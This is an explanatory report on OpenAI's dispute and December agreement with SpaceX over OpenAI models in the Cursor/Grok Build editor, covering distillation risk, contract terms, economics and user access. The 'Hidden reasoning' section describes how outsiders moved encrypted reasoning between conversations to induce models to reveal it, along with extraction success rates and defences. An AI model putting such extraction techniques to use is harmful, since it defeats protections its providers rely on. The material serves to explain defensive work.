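Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* quotes SpaceXAI as saying it cleaned the data through "deduplication, quality scoring, and domain-focused selection". These steps remove repeated, poor or irrelevant material, and a good answer from an OpenAI model would pass all of them. In the launch statements these outlets quote, SpaceXAI does not say whether it excluded rival models' outputs.

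That silence is weak evidence either way, since a launch post seldom lists what a company left out. There is also some reason to doubt that Cursor handed over OpenAI's answers. When Grok 4.5 came out, SpaceX did not yet own Cursor, which still depended on OpenAI's models and would have risked losing them by doing so. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything in its notice seven weeks later. Accusing it of sharing the answers would have strengthened OpenAI's case considerably, but OpenAI may not have known whether Cursor had shared them.

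SpaceX would find it hard to exclude OpenAI's outputs completely. Suppose an OpenAI model writes the account lock on Monday and the developer keeps it. On Tuesday she asks Grok to email the customer whenever an account locks, and the harness includes Monday's code in the request. If SpaceX deleted every record that an OpenAI model answered, Monday's code would still be in Tuesday's record. To remove it, SpaceX would need to know who or what wrote each line. Anyone training on recent public code has the same difficulty, so SpaceX could realistically promise to exclude only the answers it collects directly.

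### Contracts, separate records and audits

A contractual ban gives OpenAI a rule to enforce, but OpenAI would need evidence from inside SpaceX to know whether SpaceX is obeying it.

SpaceX could label every record with the model that answered, store OpenAI's answers separately and deny the Grok training team access to them. It could also delete the answers once the developer's session no longer needs them. Access logs would then show whether anyone had opened the stored answers through the normal route. They could not rule out a copy made before the answers were stored, because the harness needs each answer in readable form to edit a file.

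An independent auditor could also search Grok's training data for OpenAI's answers, using fingerprints (short codes computed from the text) that OpenAI kept of each answer it sent. Finding thousands of long, unusual answers would be strong evidence of copying. A few short matches would prove little, since programmers often independently write the same ten lines to check a password. Finding no matches would be reassuring only if the auditor had seen all of the training data, and even then SpaceX could have had another model reword the answers first. SpaceX would also have to show some of its most closely guarded material to an auditor OpenAI trusts.

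### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI has put much of its technical effort into protecting its models' reasoning, the working notes a model writes before its answer. OpenAI shows users only a summary of these notes. The full notes are more useful for training another model because they record how the model reached the answer, including the ideas it tried and dropped.

*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, describes how outsiders got at the notes anyway. Without breaking the encryption, they moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and induced a model to write it out in readable form. According to 日本時事新聞, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on 24 and 25 July, a figure that counts attempts rather than successes.

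OpenAI described its response on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning, and separate classifiers check the requests and answers for leaks. With GPT-6.2, it also ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if anyone changes an earlier message. In OpenAI's internal tests, six attacking models extracted reasoning from earlier requests 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

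OpenAI also tested how much the full notes help a student. An Astra-class teacher carried out programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained one copy of a student model on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and another on the full text, gave both a little reinforcement learning, and tested them on two measures of cyber ability. 日本時事新聞 reported these scores, in percent:

| Test | Stage | Reasoning allowed in the test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
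|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Maximum | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Maximum | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | Maximum | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | Maximum | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0 | 13.6 |

The full notes clearly helped when the student model could reason at length, but when it had to reason briefly, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench. Reinforcement learning also raised that student's SEC-bench Pro score from almost zero to 30.6 percent. Hiding the reasoning makes a rival's work harder, but a rival can make up much of the difference with good tasks and automatic tests, both of which Cursor's records could supply.

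The protection also causes problems for honest users. Harnesses often shorten a long conversation by summarising old messages or trimming tool results. With GPT-6.2, these changes can discard the reasoning that came after the changed text, so the model has to redo it, which takes time and money. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that developers also need the full reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong before it does something destructive.

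송 (2026), writing on the Korean news site Wikitree, presents OpenAI's extraction figures as the technical basis for the output protections in the December agreement. That is plausible, but the tests measured whether outsiders could trick a model into revealing hidden text. SpaceX receives the finished answers legitimately, and these defences do not stop it from keeping them.

Methods that look for suspicious accounts have the same limitation. OpenAI says it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Anthropic estimates, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), that its new measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. But an editor's owner would need no fake accounts or strange prompts. Its customers would send the same requests whether or not it saved the answers, so OpenAI could not tell from the traffic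 whether it was saving them.

### Making outputs harder to learn from

Researchers have also tried to make the teacher's text worse training material. Savani and colleagues' antidistillation sampling uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate which tokens would most harm a model trained on them, then makes the teacher somewhat more likely to choose those tokens. The tokens must remain plausible so that the reasoning still leads to a good answer. A setting controls how strongly the method favors harmful tokens, and raising it makes the teacher less accurate.

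Later work has found weaknesses in antidistillation sampling. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested it at three strengths, with a teacher of 1.5 billion parameters and a student of 0.5 billion, and found that further training with reinforcement learning can let the student overcome the defence. Both models are much smaller than Grok, so the result may not carry over exactly, but reinforcement learning is a normal part of training coding models. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method could make a model switch languages partway through its reasoning about an English question, even when it reached the right answer.

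A student's trainer might notice such oddities and discard the spoiled text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore targets the few sentences on which the rest of the reasoning most depends, and accounts for how easily the trainer could detect the changes. Students trained on the altered reasoning did worse than those trained on the original.

All of these methods work mainly on visible reasoning, which OpenAI already withholds. The editor still receives the code in full, and OpenAI can't secretly make that code less useful for training without giving its paying customers worse software.

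### Tracing a student to its teacher

If OpenAI could not prevent copying, it might still detect it afterwards by examining Grok. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa et al., 2025) tested whether a "student" model's writing reveals which of several candidate "teacher" models produced its training data. Shared phrases were an unreliable guide, but students tended to reproduce their teachers' grammatical patterns. The tests used tasks such as summarising and answering questions, which allow more freedom in writing than coding does.

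A deliberately planted mark would be better evidence than a resemblance between the models. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriting the teacher model's reasoning to make it less useful to a student model and to plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that the teacher's owner can later look for in the student. Code leaves less room for a watermark because there are only so many sensible ways to write an account lock. Developers' edits would also remove some of the pattern.

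Even a convincing match between Grok and an OpenAI model would not show that Grok was trained on answers sent to Grok Build. The resemblance could also have come from ChatGPT text on the public web or from the distillation Musk has already admitted. To identify Grok Build as the source, OpenAI would have to use a watermark only in answers sent there, then find it in a version of Grok trained after the watermarking began.

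## What did the companies agree in December, and what is undisclosed?

OpenAI did not cut off Cursor on 12 November, the shutoff date it had proposed. On 2 December, it announced an agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the editor, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. The agreement also strengthens protections covering how SpaceX's tool may use the models and their outputs. The companies have not published the contract or disclosed its price, its duration or how OpenAI will check that SpaceX complies.

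### The November extension

Reports from December leave little doubt that OpenAI extended Cursor's access. Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, says the extension was temporary and ran beyond the deadline. Constantin also wrote that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived. Pearl inferred from OpenAI's blog post that the company "appears to have kept delaying" the shutoff, which suggests more than one postponement. None gives a new date.

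The original date was never very firm. On a help page for Cursor's users, OpenAI promised to share the official termination date once both companies had confirmed it. OpenAI also said there that Cursor could end access sooner.

OpenAI may have needed SpaceX's consent to extend. If the change-of-control clause required the contract to end within 90 days of the merger, as the dates suggest, supplying Cursor after 12 November put OpenAI's right to end it at risk. Companies usually handle this with a short written agreement that the extra time does not affect either side's rights. Nobody has reported one here, but SpaceX would have had little reason to refuse, since it kept the models in the meantime.

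The extension may not have given Cursor's users anything new. In August, OpenAI had refused to supply future models, and The Next Web (2026) stated that this included Astra. If OpenAI kept to that refusal, Cursor's users spent the autumn with the OpenAI models they had in August, while OpenAI released GPT-6 and then GPT-6.2 elsewhere.

### The announcements of 2 December

Grok Build announced the deal first, posting on X that the tool now carried the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2. OpenAI posted its own announcement minutes later, according to Constantin. It called the agreement "good news for builders" and said the two companies' teams had made "important technical progress" together. OpenAI also added the new agreement to its August post, which explains why it could not be confident in SpaceX.

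OpenAI's updated post says the agreement "keeps" its models in Grok Build, while its post on X says the agreement "brings" them there, "including Astra". Both verbs would be accurate if the older models had stayed throughout and Astra was new to the tool.

The deal also extends beyond the editor. EconoTimes' *Grok Build Adds OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Models to Terminal Coding Agent* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol became available in the terminal agent on the same day. Two days earlier, the agent had gained models from Anthropic and Google but none from OpenAI. The agent was originally a product of xAI, which OpenAI had accused of violating its terms. In August, OpenAI was unwilling to keep supplying Cursor under SpaceX's ownership, but by December it was supplying both the editor and the agent.

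When it confirmed the deal, Grok Build said it was "committed to supporting a variety of third-party models" so that users could choose among them. Pearl describes this as a SpaceX statement to Reuters, but the Reuters text in Dunya News attributes it to Grok Build and does not specify where it appeared. The original wording addresses the reader as "you", so it may well come from the public post on X. Either way, it commits SpaceX to supporting a variety of models without specifying how long any one company's models will stay.

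### The known terms

The companies' statements and the press reports give four terms:

- OpenAI's models remain available in Grok Build.
- The models on offer include the GPT-6 family, with Astra and Sol 6.2.
- OpenAI will expand access to Astra to "more developers and businesses".
- Stronger protections govern how OpenAI's models and their outputs can be used.

OpenAI also mentioned improvements to its own safeguards. These may not be part of the contract, since OpenAI can make them without SpaceX.

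The promise to expand access to Astra is vague. It may only mean that Grok Build's users can now choose Astra, in which case it adds nothing to the second term. It could also mean that some customers will get access later than others. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a few partners, and it has not said whether Grok Build's users get the same permissions as people who use Astra in Codex.

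"Stronger" is also vague, because OpenAI did not say what it was comparing the protections with. The natural comparison is the old Cursor contract, signed when Cursor was independent. OpenAI tightened its general usage policies on 20 November, so a new contract that only adopted those policies might already be stronger. SpaceX may therefore have accepted special restrictions, or only the ones that now apply to everybody.

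### How the terms compare with OpenAI's August objections

The December terms address some of OpenAI's objections much better than others:

| OpenAI's concern in August | What it announced in December | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| xAI had violated OpenAI's terms, which Musk's testimony linked to distillation | Stronger protections on the use of models and outputs | The exact rules, and how OpenAI checks compliance |
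| OpenAI was more accountable for how customers used Astra | Better safeguards of its own, and wider access to Astra | What Grok Build tells OpenAI about its users |
| Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI | A new agreement with SpaceX | What happens if SpaceX breaks it |
| OpenAI had only a limited time to cancel the Cursor contract | Nothing specific | Whether OpenAI has a new right to cancel |

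The output protections address the worry about distillation only if SpaceX follows them. OpenAI already had a rule against training competing models on its outputs, and it complained in August that Musk's companies did not keep to such rules. More precise wording could close loopholes, but OpenAI would still need a way to check whether SpaceX was obeying, and neither company has published anything that shows how OpenAI would do that.

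Adding Astra also gave SpaceX more to gain from breaking the rules. IDC (2026) wrote in September that outputs from Cursor could be valuable training data for Grok, particularly if Cursor received future models such as Astra.

The December agreement may be legally stronger for OpenAI because of who made the promise. In August, OpenAI referred to its "custom agreement with Cursor", whereas the December agreement is with SpaceX. If SpaceX itself signed, the company that trains Grok is bound directly, and OpenAI would not have to argue that a promise by Anysphere also covered its parent. This is an inference from two short phrases, and companies' announcements are often imprecise about which company signed.

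The agreement also looks better for OpenAI than the shutoff it had planned, because it at least gives OpenAI a promise to enforce. The help page advised Cursor's users to bring their own OpenAI key or install OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor, so code written by OpenAI's models would still have ended up in an editor that SpaceX owned. The developer would have had a contract with OpenAI, but SpaceX might no longer have had one covering that code. Fewer answers would probably have passed through the editor, but OpenAI would have had less say over what SpaceX did with them.

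OpenAI's position on Astra changed the most. In August, it cited Astra's arrival as a reason for more caution about Cursor, and in December it advertised the model as part of the deal. The objection about Astra was easier to meet than the one about distillation, because OpenAI runs Astra on computers it controls. It can refuse a dangerous request or stop a suspicious task without relying on SpaceX's honesty, though it would still need Grok Build's help to tell users apart. It has no such control over answers SpaceX has already received.

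No term in the new contract can fully answer the complaint about Twitter, because OpenAI had argued that a company under Musk might not honour its contracts. Penalties, inspections or a quick way to cut off access would give SpaceX more reason to keep its promises, but OpenAI has not said whether it obtained any of these.

### What "technical progress" could mean

OpenAI said in its announcement that the companies made the technical progress "together" and that it "will allow us to keep our models available". The progress therefore seems to have involved work on both sides and to have mattered to the deal. Neither company has described it further, so the possibilities below are inferences.

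One possible reading is that OpenAI meant its defences against people extracting its models' hidden reasoning, which 송 presents as a condition of the agreement. The timing fits this reading, because OpenAI published its test results twelve days before the deal. But OpenAI ran those tests on its own models, so the tests do not explain what SpaceX's engineers contributed.

SpaceX may also have had to adapt its harness to these defences, because GPT-6.2 can lose some of its reasoning when a harness shortens a long conversation. That would be joint work, but it seems more like ordinary product engineering than something that could save a contract.

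The companies may instead have built a better way to trace misuse. Grok Build could attach a stable label to each user's requests and block any user OpenAI flagged. This would address OpenAI's concern about Astra, and both companies would have to build part of it. OpenAI could check some of it itself by seeing whether the labels arrived and whether a blocked user stopped sending requests.

Another possibility is a system that keeps OpenAI's answers away from the people and computers that train Grok. SpaceX would have to do most of the work, perhaps to a design that OpenAI had approved. This would address the worry about distillation most directly, but it would be the hardest option for OpenAI to verify from outside.

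Tracing misuse and separating the answers fit OpenAI's wording better than the reasoning defences do, because both measures need SpaceX's cooperation and address an objection OpenAI raised in August. The wording may also be partly diplomatic. OpenAI had said publicly that it could not be confident in SpaceX, and crediting engineers with the solution let it change course without saying that it now trusted Musk.

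### What the companies have not disclosed

Dunya News reports that neither company disclosed financial terms, and Pearl reports that they did not say whether money changed hands to make the deal possible. Grok Build presumably still pays OpenAI for the computing its users consume, as Cursor did. The new agreement might also include a discount, a minimum spend or a one-off payment in either direction. OpenAI had expected more than $1 billion a year from Cursor, so a 10 percent change in price would be worth about $100 million a year at that level of use.

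The announcements do not say how long the agreement lasts. Businesses can plan around a deal of several years, but with a one-year deal the companies could be negotiating again by the autumn of 2027.

It is also unclear how either side could end the agreement early. The old clause let OpenAI leave because Cursor had changed owners, but a similar clause would be of little use now unless SpaceX sold Grok Build. OpenAI would probably want the right to suspend access quickly if it suspected misuse. SpaceX would want long notice and a high standard of proof, so that OpenAI could not use a vague suspicion to remove its models from a competing tool.

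The length of the contract does not determine whether SpaceX will get future models. In August, OpenAI refused to give Cursor new models even though it planned to continue the contract for nearly eleven more weeks. The same could happen again if the new agreement covers only the GPT-6 family. A promise of every new model on its release day would be much more valuable to SpaceX, but neither company has announced one.

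The exact limits on outputs matter because SpaceX could use OpenAI's models to improve Grok without training on their text, for instance by having them grade Grok's code. OpenAI's general policies forbid this, but the contract may not repeat the ban. OpenAI had also supplied Cursor for nearly four years before the deal. If the new limits cover only outputs produced after 2 December, any stored outputs from before then would remain under the old contract, whose text is also private.

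The most important unknown is whether OpenAI can inspect SpaceX's records or send an independent auditor to do so. In its August notice, OpenAI relied on Musk's testimony to claim that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Without a right to inspect, OpenAI might again have to wait for someone to admit a violation in court.

### Gizmodo's account of the deal

Writing about the agreement for the technology site Gizmodo, Pearl said that Musk and Altman may never again sit comfortably side by side, but their products could once more "hang out". The two men did not have to make peace for their companies to do business.

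OpenAI's stated objections concerned contracts, distillation and control over Astra, and the new terms address at least some of them. OpenAI's existing models kept working in the editor throughout the autumn. The two companies still compete, because Grok Build offers SpaceX's own models alongside OpenAI's.

Pearl's article also says OpenAI originally imposed the ban because Cursor had allegedly broken its contract, but OpenAI had accused Twitter and xAI, and had praised Cursor's team. The new protections therefore have to restrain the part of SpaceX that trains Grok, and OpenAI's good relations with Cursor's team do little to guarantee that.

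## Why did both companies prefer a deal?

OpenAI probably wanted a deal to keep a very large customer and bind SpaceX to stricter rules. SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for an editor whose users expect a choice of models, and its own models trailed the leading ones. Neither company has explained its reasons beyond the public statements, so most of the evidence for why they preferred a deal concerns what each stood to lose without one.

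### The 5 percent figure

Late on the day OpenAI gave notice, Michael Truell posted on X that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, according to 凤凰网科技. The figure made the loss sound minor. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core products, replied that the number of tokens a model handles does not measure revenue or value, and asked Truell to show how he had calculated the 5 percent.

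Sottiaux had a point. It is unclear from the press accounts whether "traffic" meant requests or tokens, or which of the editor's functions Truell counted. Besides answering typed requests, Cursor suggests code as the developer types. According to Sacra, Cursor built specialised models for these frequent suggestions, which involve reading a lot of code and writing little. If Truell included them, OpenAI's share of the harder work was probably well above 5 percent.

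A small share of an editor's requests can account for a large share of its spending on models. For example, at invented prices, an editor might make 95 automatic suggestions in a day at a tenth of a cent each and send five difficult jobs to an OpenAI model at 20 cents each. OpenAI would handle 5 percent of the requests but receive $1.00 of the $1.095 spent, or 91 percent.

Anthropic's Claude was one of several models that made up the other 95 percent. Cursor also offered Google's models, its own Composer models and, from July, Grok 4.5. Truell's figure does not show each model's share.

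### The reported value of the contract

OpenAI estimated in the spring that Cursor would bring it more than $1 billion a year, according to the WIRED report summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026). Cursor's annualised revenue was about $3 billion at the end of April, so OpenAI expected to receive roughly a third as much as Cursor was taking in.

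That is hard to reconcile with 5 percent of traffic, unless the work that went to OpenAI was unusually expensive or OpenAI's share fell sharply between spring and August. Both are plausible, and Grok 4.5 came out in that period, when SpaceX had good reason to steer users towards it. Neither figure is neutral evidence, though, because Truell was reassuring customers who had just learned that they would lose some of their models, and WIRED's figures came from unnamed people.

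If Truell's figure fairly reflected OpenAI's importance, SpaceX could have dropped the models without losing much. But if the billion-dollar estimate still held in August, both companies had a lot to lose, because Cursor's customers were using OpenAI's models heavily.

OpenAI's plan to go public in 2027 made the money more useful but also gave the company a reason to be careful. 凤凰网科技 notes that OpenAI was trying to show investors a steadier business, ideally one that did not rely too much on Musk's goodwill. A billion dollars a year from a company Musk controls would increase both OpenAI's revenue and that reliance.

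### Anthropic's response

Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said Anthropic planned to add computing power for Claude models in Cursor, Shah and Kalia reported. This weakened OpenAI's position, since many developers who lost its models could switch to Claude, a strong alternative, without installing Codex or leaving Cursor.

By late August, Anthropic had been buying computing power from SpaceX for five months, according to State of AI. A quarrel over the editor could have put that supply at risk. OpenAI is not reported to have had a similar arrangement. Anthropic might otherwise have welcomed Cursor's trouble, because its own tool, Claude Code, was a competitor. Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualised revenue in late 2025 and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Sacra.

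By then, SpaceX was used to doing business with AI companies on a large scale. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that it had signed another computing customer, which would pay $1.11 billion a month from 1 December, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). That is about $13.3 billion a year, nearly three times the roughly $4.6 billion a year implied by Cursor's revenue in its first seven weeks under SpaceX. Johnsen did not name the customer. The contract began the day before OpenAI announced its deal, but the report does not connect the two.

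Anthropic's promise also gave SpaceX a reason to want OpenAI back. Without OpenAI, the editor would have depended more on Anthropic, which sells a competing tool. With both suppliers, SpaceX can move users to one if the other raises its prices or withdraws. Neither company has mentioned this motive, but any buyer with two main suppliers would see the advantage.

### When a lab gains by cutting off a rival's tool

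A lab that stops supplying a rival's tool loses what it earned there, and gets some of it back if users follow its models to its own tool. Let *w* be the lab's monthly margin (what it keeps after costs) on each user it supplies through the rival's tool. Let *m* be its monthly margin on each user of its own tool, and *d* the share of lost users who move there. Cutting off the rival pays only if

$$d \times m > w$$

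Suppose *w* is $10 and *m* is $30. The lab breaks even if a third of the lost users move to its own tool. If 20 percent move, it gains an average of $6 per lost user but loses $10, a net loss of $4. If half move, it gains $15, a net gain of $5. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI has published neither margin.

The contract is reportedly worth $1 billion a year. To replace that with subscriptions at $20 a month, OpenAI would need roughly 4.2 million new subscribers, assuming it kept the same percentage of each dollar from Cursor as from its own subscriptions. Business customers pay more, so the real number would be lower, but Cursor users who already paid for Codex would add no revenue.

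Some developers would have taken neither route. Reece (2026), in *More on Cursor*, pointed out that they could still enter an OpenAI key and pay by the token, so OpenAI would have earned money from them even if they didn't move to Codex. If a fifth of the lost users had done this at a margin of $10 each, OpenAI would have recovered another $2 per lost user, and the share who needed to move to Codex would have fallen from 33 to about 27 percent.

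The formula also leaves out the two considerations that probably mattered most to OpenAI. Supplying a rival can help it train a better model, which costs the lab future customers. Cutting the rival off can damage the lab's reputation with developers. If *h* is the monthly harm from helping the rival, and *r* the monthly cost to the lab's reputation, both per user, the condition becomes

$$d \times m + h > w + r$$

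This example uses the earlier margins and assumes that 20 percent of users move and that the reputational cost is zero. If OpenAI put the harm from helping Grok at $6, the left side would be $12 and OpenAI would do better to cut off Cursor. If new protections reduced that harm to $2, the left side would be $8 and OpenAI would do better to keep supplying the models. OpenAI could therefore have been right, by its own estimates, both to give notice in August and to sign in December, even if it never came to trust Musk.

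Astra complicates this account, because an excellent model that developers could not get in Cursor should have drawn more of them to Codex and made a cutoff more attractive. If OpenAI withheld the GPT-6 models from Cursor all autumn, as it had said it would, it had several weeks to see how many developers moved before it gave up that advantage. Perhaps too few moved, or OpenAI cared more about the revenue and the new protections, but neither company has published figures on switching.

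Damage to OpenAI's reputation is also hard to measure. The developer Reece (2026) wrote on the night of the notice that it would "burn some goodwill" at a time when OpenAI was doing well with developers. Shopifreaks and 凤凰网科技 both report that OpenAI conceded this risk. OpenAI was less direct in its August statement, where it called the decision "incredibly tough", wrote that it cared about making its models broadly available, and acknowledged that developers would be most affected. That shows some concern about how developers would react, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI lost many of them.

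### What SpaceX stood to lose

SpaceX might have made more money without OpenAI's models if enough of the developers who used them had switched to Grok. Suppose a developer pays $40 a month for the editor. When she uses OpenAI's models, SpaceX pays OpenAI $30 and keeps $10. When she uses Grok, SpaceX spends $15 running the model and keeps $25. On these invented figures, losing OpenAI's models would raise SpaceX's profit if fewer than 60 percent of the developers who used them left.

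Business customers change the result, because a company often chooses one tool for everyone. Take a firm with 500 developers, of whom 50 depend on OpenAI's models and the other 450 are happy with Grok. SpaceX keeps $11,750 a month from this firm:

50 × $10 + 450 × $25 = $11,750

If all 500 switched to Grok, SpaceX would keep $12,500, a gain of $750. If the firm moved everyone to another editor, SpaceX would lose the whole $11,750. SpaceX would therefore be worse off on average if the firm had more than a 6 percent chance of leaving. So a model that only a tenth of a firm's developers need can be worth keeping, even when SpaceX earns less from it than from Grok.

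Cursor had thousands of business customers in the spring, and the purchase price was based on the expectation that it would keep growing. The investor Tunguz wrote in April that success in AI coding takes computing power, models and distribution, meaning a product that already reaches developers. He noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had all three. Cursor had the distribution and xAI had the computing power, but xAI's Grok models had collapsed in popularity earlier in the year. Until SpaceX had a leading model, it needed other companies' models to keep the distribution it had bought with Cursor.

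Musk seems to have shared this low opinion of Grok's position. In August, he told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind". He reportedly contrasted it with Tesla and SpaceX, which he called dominant in their markets, and added that he was not used to losing. He also praised Anthropic, according to Pearl. The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Musk's public admission in March that xAI "was not built right first time around".

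Pearl cites Bloomberg reporting that, before the purchase, xAI's own employees often used Claude when they had an AI write code. If SpaceX's engineers preferred a rival's model, the company could hardly expect its customers to settle for Grok.

Musk's remarks also help explain why OpenAI was wary. He reportedly told the staff that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. A company with that aim has a strong reason to use whatever training data it can get, so OpenAI wanted limits on what SpaceX did with the outputs of OpenAI's models. The same aim made SpaceX want those models in its editor.

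The renaming may have made a deal more urgent. It had already raised doubts about the editor's neutrality, and losing OpenAI's models soon afterwards would have confirmed them. Faisal (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the agreement lifted the "biggest cloud" over the tool. However, the companies must have been negotiating before that week, so the renaming can at most have sped up the talks.

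### Ranking the explanations

A good explanation has to account for the change between August and December. OpenAI already knew in August what Cursor was worth and how developers might react, and it gave notice anyway. In order of the evidence for them, the explanations are:

1. **OpenAI got terms it could accept.** This is the only explanation that either company has given for the reversal, and it identifies something that changed. Sottiaux said in August that the dispute "boils down to trust", according to Beam AI, and in December OpenAI credited technical progress and announced stronger protections. OpenAI would naturally prefer this explanation to one about money, and outsiders can't judge the terms without seeing them.
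2. **SpaceX needed to offer other companies' models.** Its conduct supports this as well as its statements. Truell began talks at once, despite Musk's public indifference, and SpaceX added Anthropic's and Google's models to its terminal agent before it had a deal with OpenAI. This explains why SpaceX would accept new restrictions, though it doesn't show how much it conceded.
3. **OpenAI wanted the revenue and the developers.** The reported sum is large and OpenAI had said it wanted its models widely available. But it had been prepared to lose both in August, so this explains why it kept talking better than why it changed its mind.
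4. **OpenAI gave notice to get a better contract.** The dates fit, and OpenAI did come away with stronger protections. No insider or document has confirmed that this was the plan, and the outcome would look the same if OpenAI had really meant to leave and then received a good offer.
5. **Musk and Altman made peace.** Altman's remark in October that he would still work with Musk shows only that he was willing to do business.

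The first three explanations are compatible and probably all played a part. SpaceX needed the models, so it had a reason to accept OpenAI's conditions. Those conditions let OpenAI keep the revenue with less fear of training a competitor.

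## What does the agreement change for people who use Grok Build?

Developers can now pick OpenAI's newest models from Grok Build's own menu, which they could not do in the three months after the August notice. The older models remained available throughout. But new subscribers pay for OpenAI's models by the token on top of their subscription, because SpaceX changed the plans between late August and late November, and neither company has said this will be reversed.

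### Access before, during and after the notice

Before the notice, a developer on one of Cursor's main paid plans could use OpenAI's models as part of their subscription. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs*, a log of edits to Cursor's documentation, shows that on 24 August the Pro, Pro Plus and Ultra plans included a pool of usage for third-party models. Cursor had just dropped a promise that this pool was worth "at least $20".

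| | Before 28 August | From the notice to 2 December | If OpenAI had cut access | Since 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's older models | In the menu | In the menu | Gone from the menu | In the menu |
| OpenAI's new models | In the menu | Withheld | Withheld | GPT-6 family in the menu |
| Who bills for OpenAI usage | Cursor | Cursor | OpenAI or a cloud provider | SpaceX |

The GPT-6 models first appeared in the menu on 2 December. By the end of October, OpenAI's rate card for Enterprise customers listed GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol for use in Codex. On 23 November, the newest OpenAI models in Cursor's *Models & Pricing* were still the three versions of GPT-5.6. Before 2 December, developers could use GPT-6 in the Cursor window only by installing OpenAI's Codex extension, which bypasses Cursor's menu.

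According to Tech Dev Notes, Cursor kept adding other companies' models in the four weeks after the notice: Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. People who stayed with OpenAI's models in Cursor fell further behind with each release.

Access to OpenAI's models also depends on the user's plan. By 23 November, SpaceX was selling Cursor as part of The X Subscription, which also covers Grok and X. The Free plan and the $8 Plus plan include no third-party models. Premium, at $30 a month, and the more expensive Super and Ultra plans let subscribers buy third-party models at the model maker's list price with prepaid credit. People on older plans can keep them, and most of those plans still include a monthly pool for third-party models. The agreement therefore changes nothing for Plus subscribers, who would have to move to Premium to use Astra.

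### Bringing your own key

Under the planned cutoff, a developer who used her own API key would have paid OpenAI for each token, even if she had a ChatGPT subscription, because the subscription does not cover API use.

A key works only for Chat and Agent requests that run locally, in the desktop app. OpenAI lists the features that reject it:

- Tab, which suggests code as the developer types
- Auto, which chooses a model for her
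- Cloud and background agents, which work on remote computers
- Automations
- The command-line tool, and the API and SDK that other programs use to control Cursor

So she could ask an OpenAI model to write the account lock while she watched, but she could not use her key to have a cloud agent write it overnight.

The choice of models may be a worse problem. Cursor's *Bring your own API key* lists only "Standard, non-reasoning chat models" for OpenAI. OpenAI's leading coding models all reason before they answer, so on a strict reading a key would unlock none of the models developers would miss most. OpenAI's help page mentions no such limit, and an older reply in the Cursor forum thread *Please describe how OpenAI keys is working* lists o3, a reasoning model, as covered. Cursor's wording may be out of date, or the restriction may be newer than the reply. A developer can check by adding a key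 and looking at the menu.

Companies that buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure or Amazon Bedrock can connect those accounts instead. Cursor does not mention the non-reasoning limit for either, but the limits on features are the same.

Using your own API key can also lead to a second bill. In *Cursor not respecting BYOK in Cloud Agents*, TomO reported that local agents correctly charged an Anthropic account, while cloud agents charged Cursor's pay-as-you-go usage. TomO was told on the forum that cloud agents do not support users' own keys. Subscribers on the Plus plan cannot use their own keys. On Teams and Enterprise plans, most third-party models carry a fee of $0.25 per million tokens even when customers use their own keys.

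Using a customer's own key also doesn't keep code away from SpaceX, because Cursor routes every request through its own servers, where it builds the final prompt. The model maker's privacy policy applies to requests made with that key, instead of Cursor's Zero Data Retention policy.

### Codex and other labs' models

The Codex extension puts OpenAI's agent in a panel inside the editor. Developers can use it with either a ChatGPT subscription or an API key, and OpenAI bills them in both cases. They get OpenAI's models without switching editors or waiting for SpaceX to add them. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol was available only in Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for office tasks.

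But she gives up Cursor's harness for that work. Cursor's Chat, Agent, Tab and cloud agents still use the models Cursor supplies, so she has two agents with separate conversations and settings. If she signs in to Codex with an API key, requests above 272,000 input tokens cost twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output. OpenAI does not apply this surcharge to people who sign in with ChatGPT.

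The easiest option was to choose another model from the menu. Claude, Gemini and Grok work with Cursor's harness, and Cursor handles the billing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* suggested that people with no attachment to GPT might "barely notice the change". That is probably true for routine work, but less likely to be true for a team that has spent months adapting its instructions to one model.

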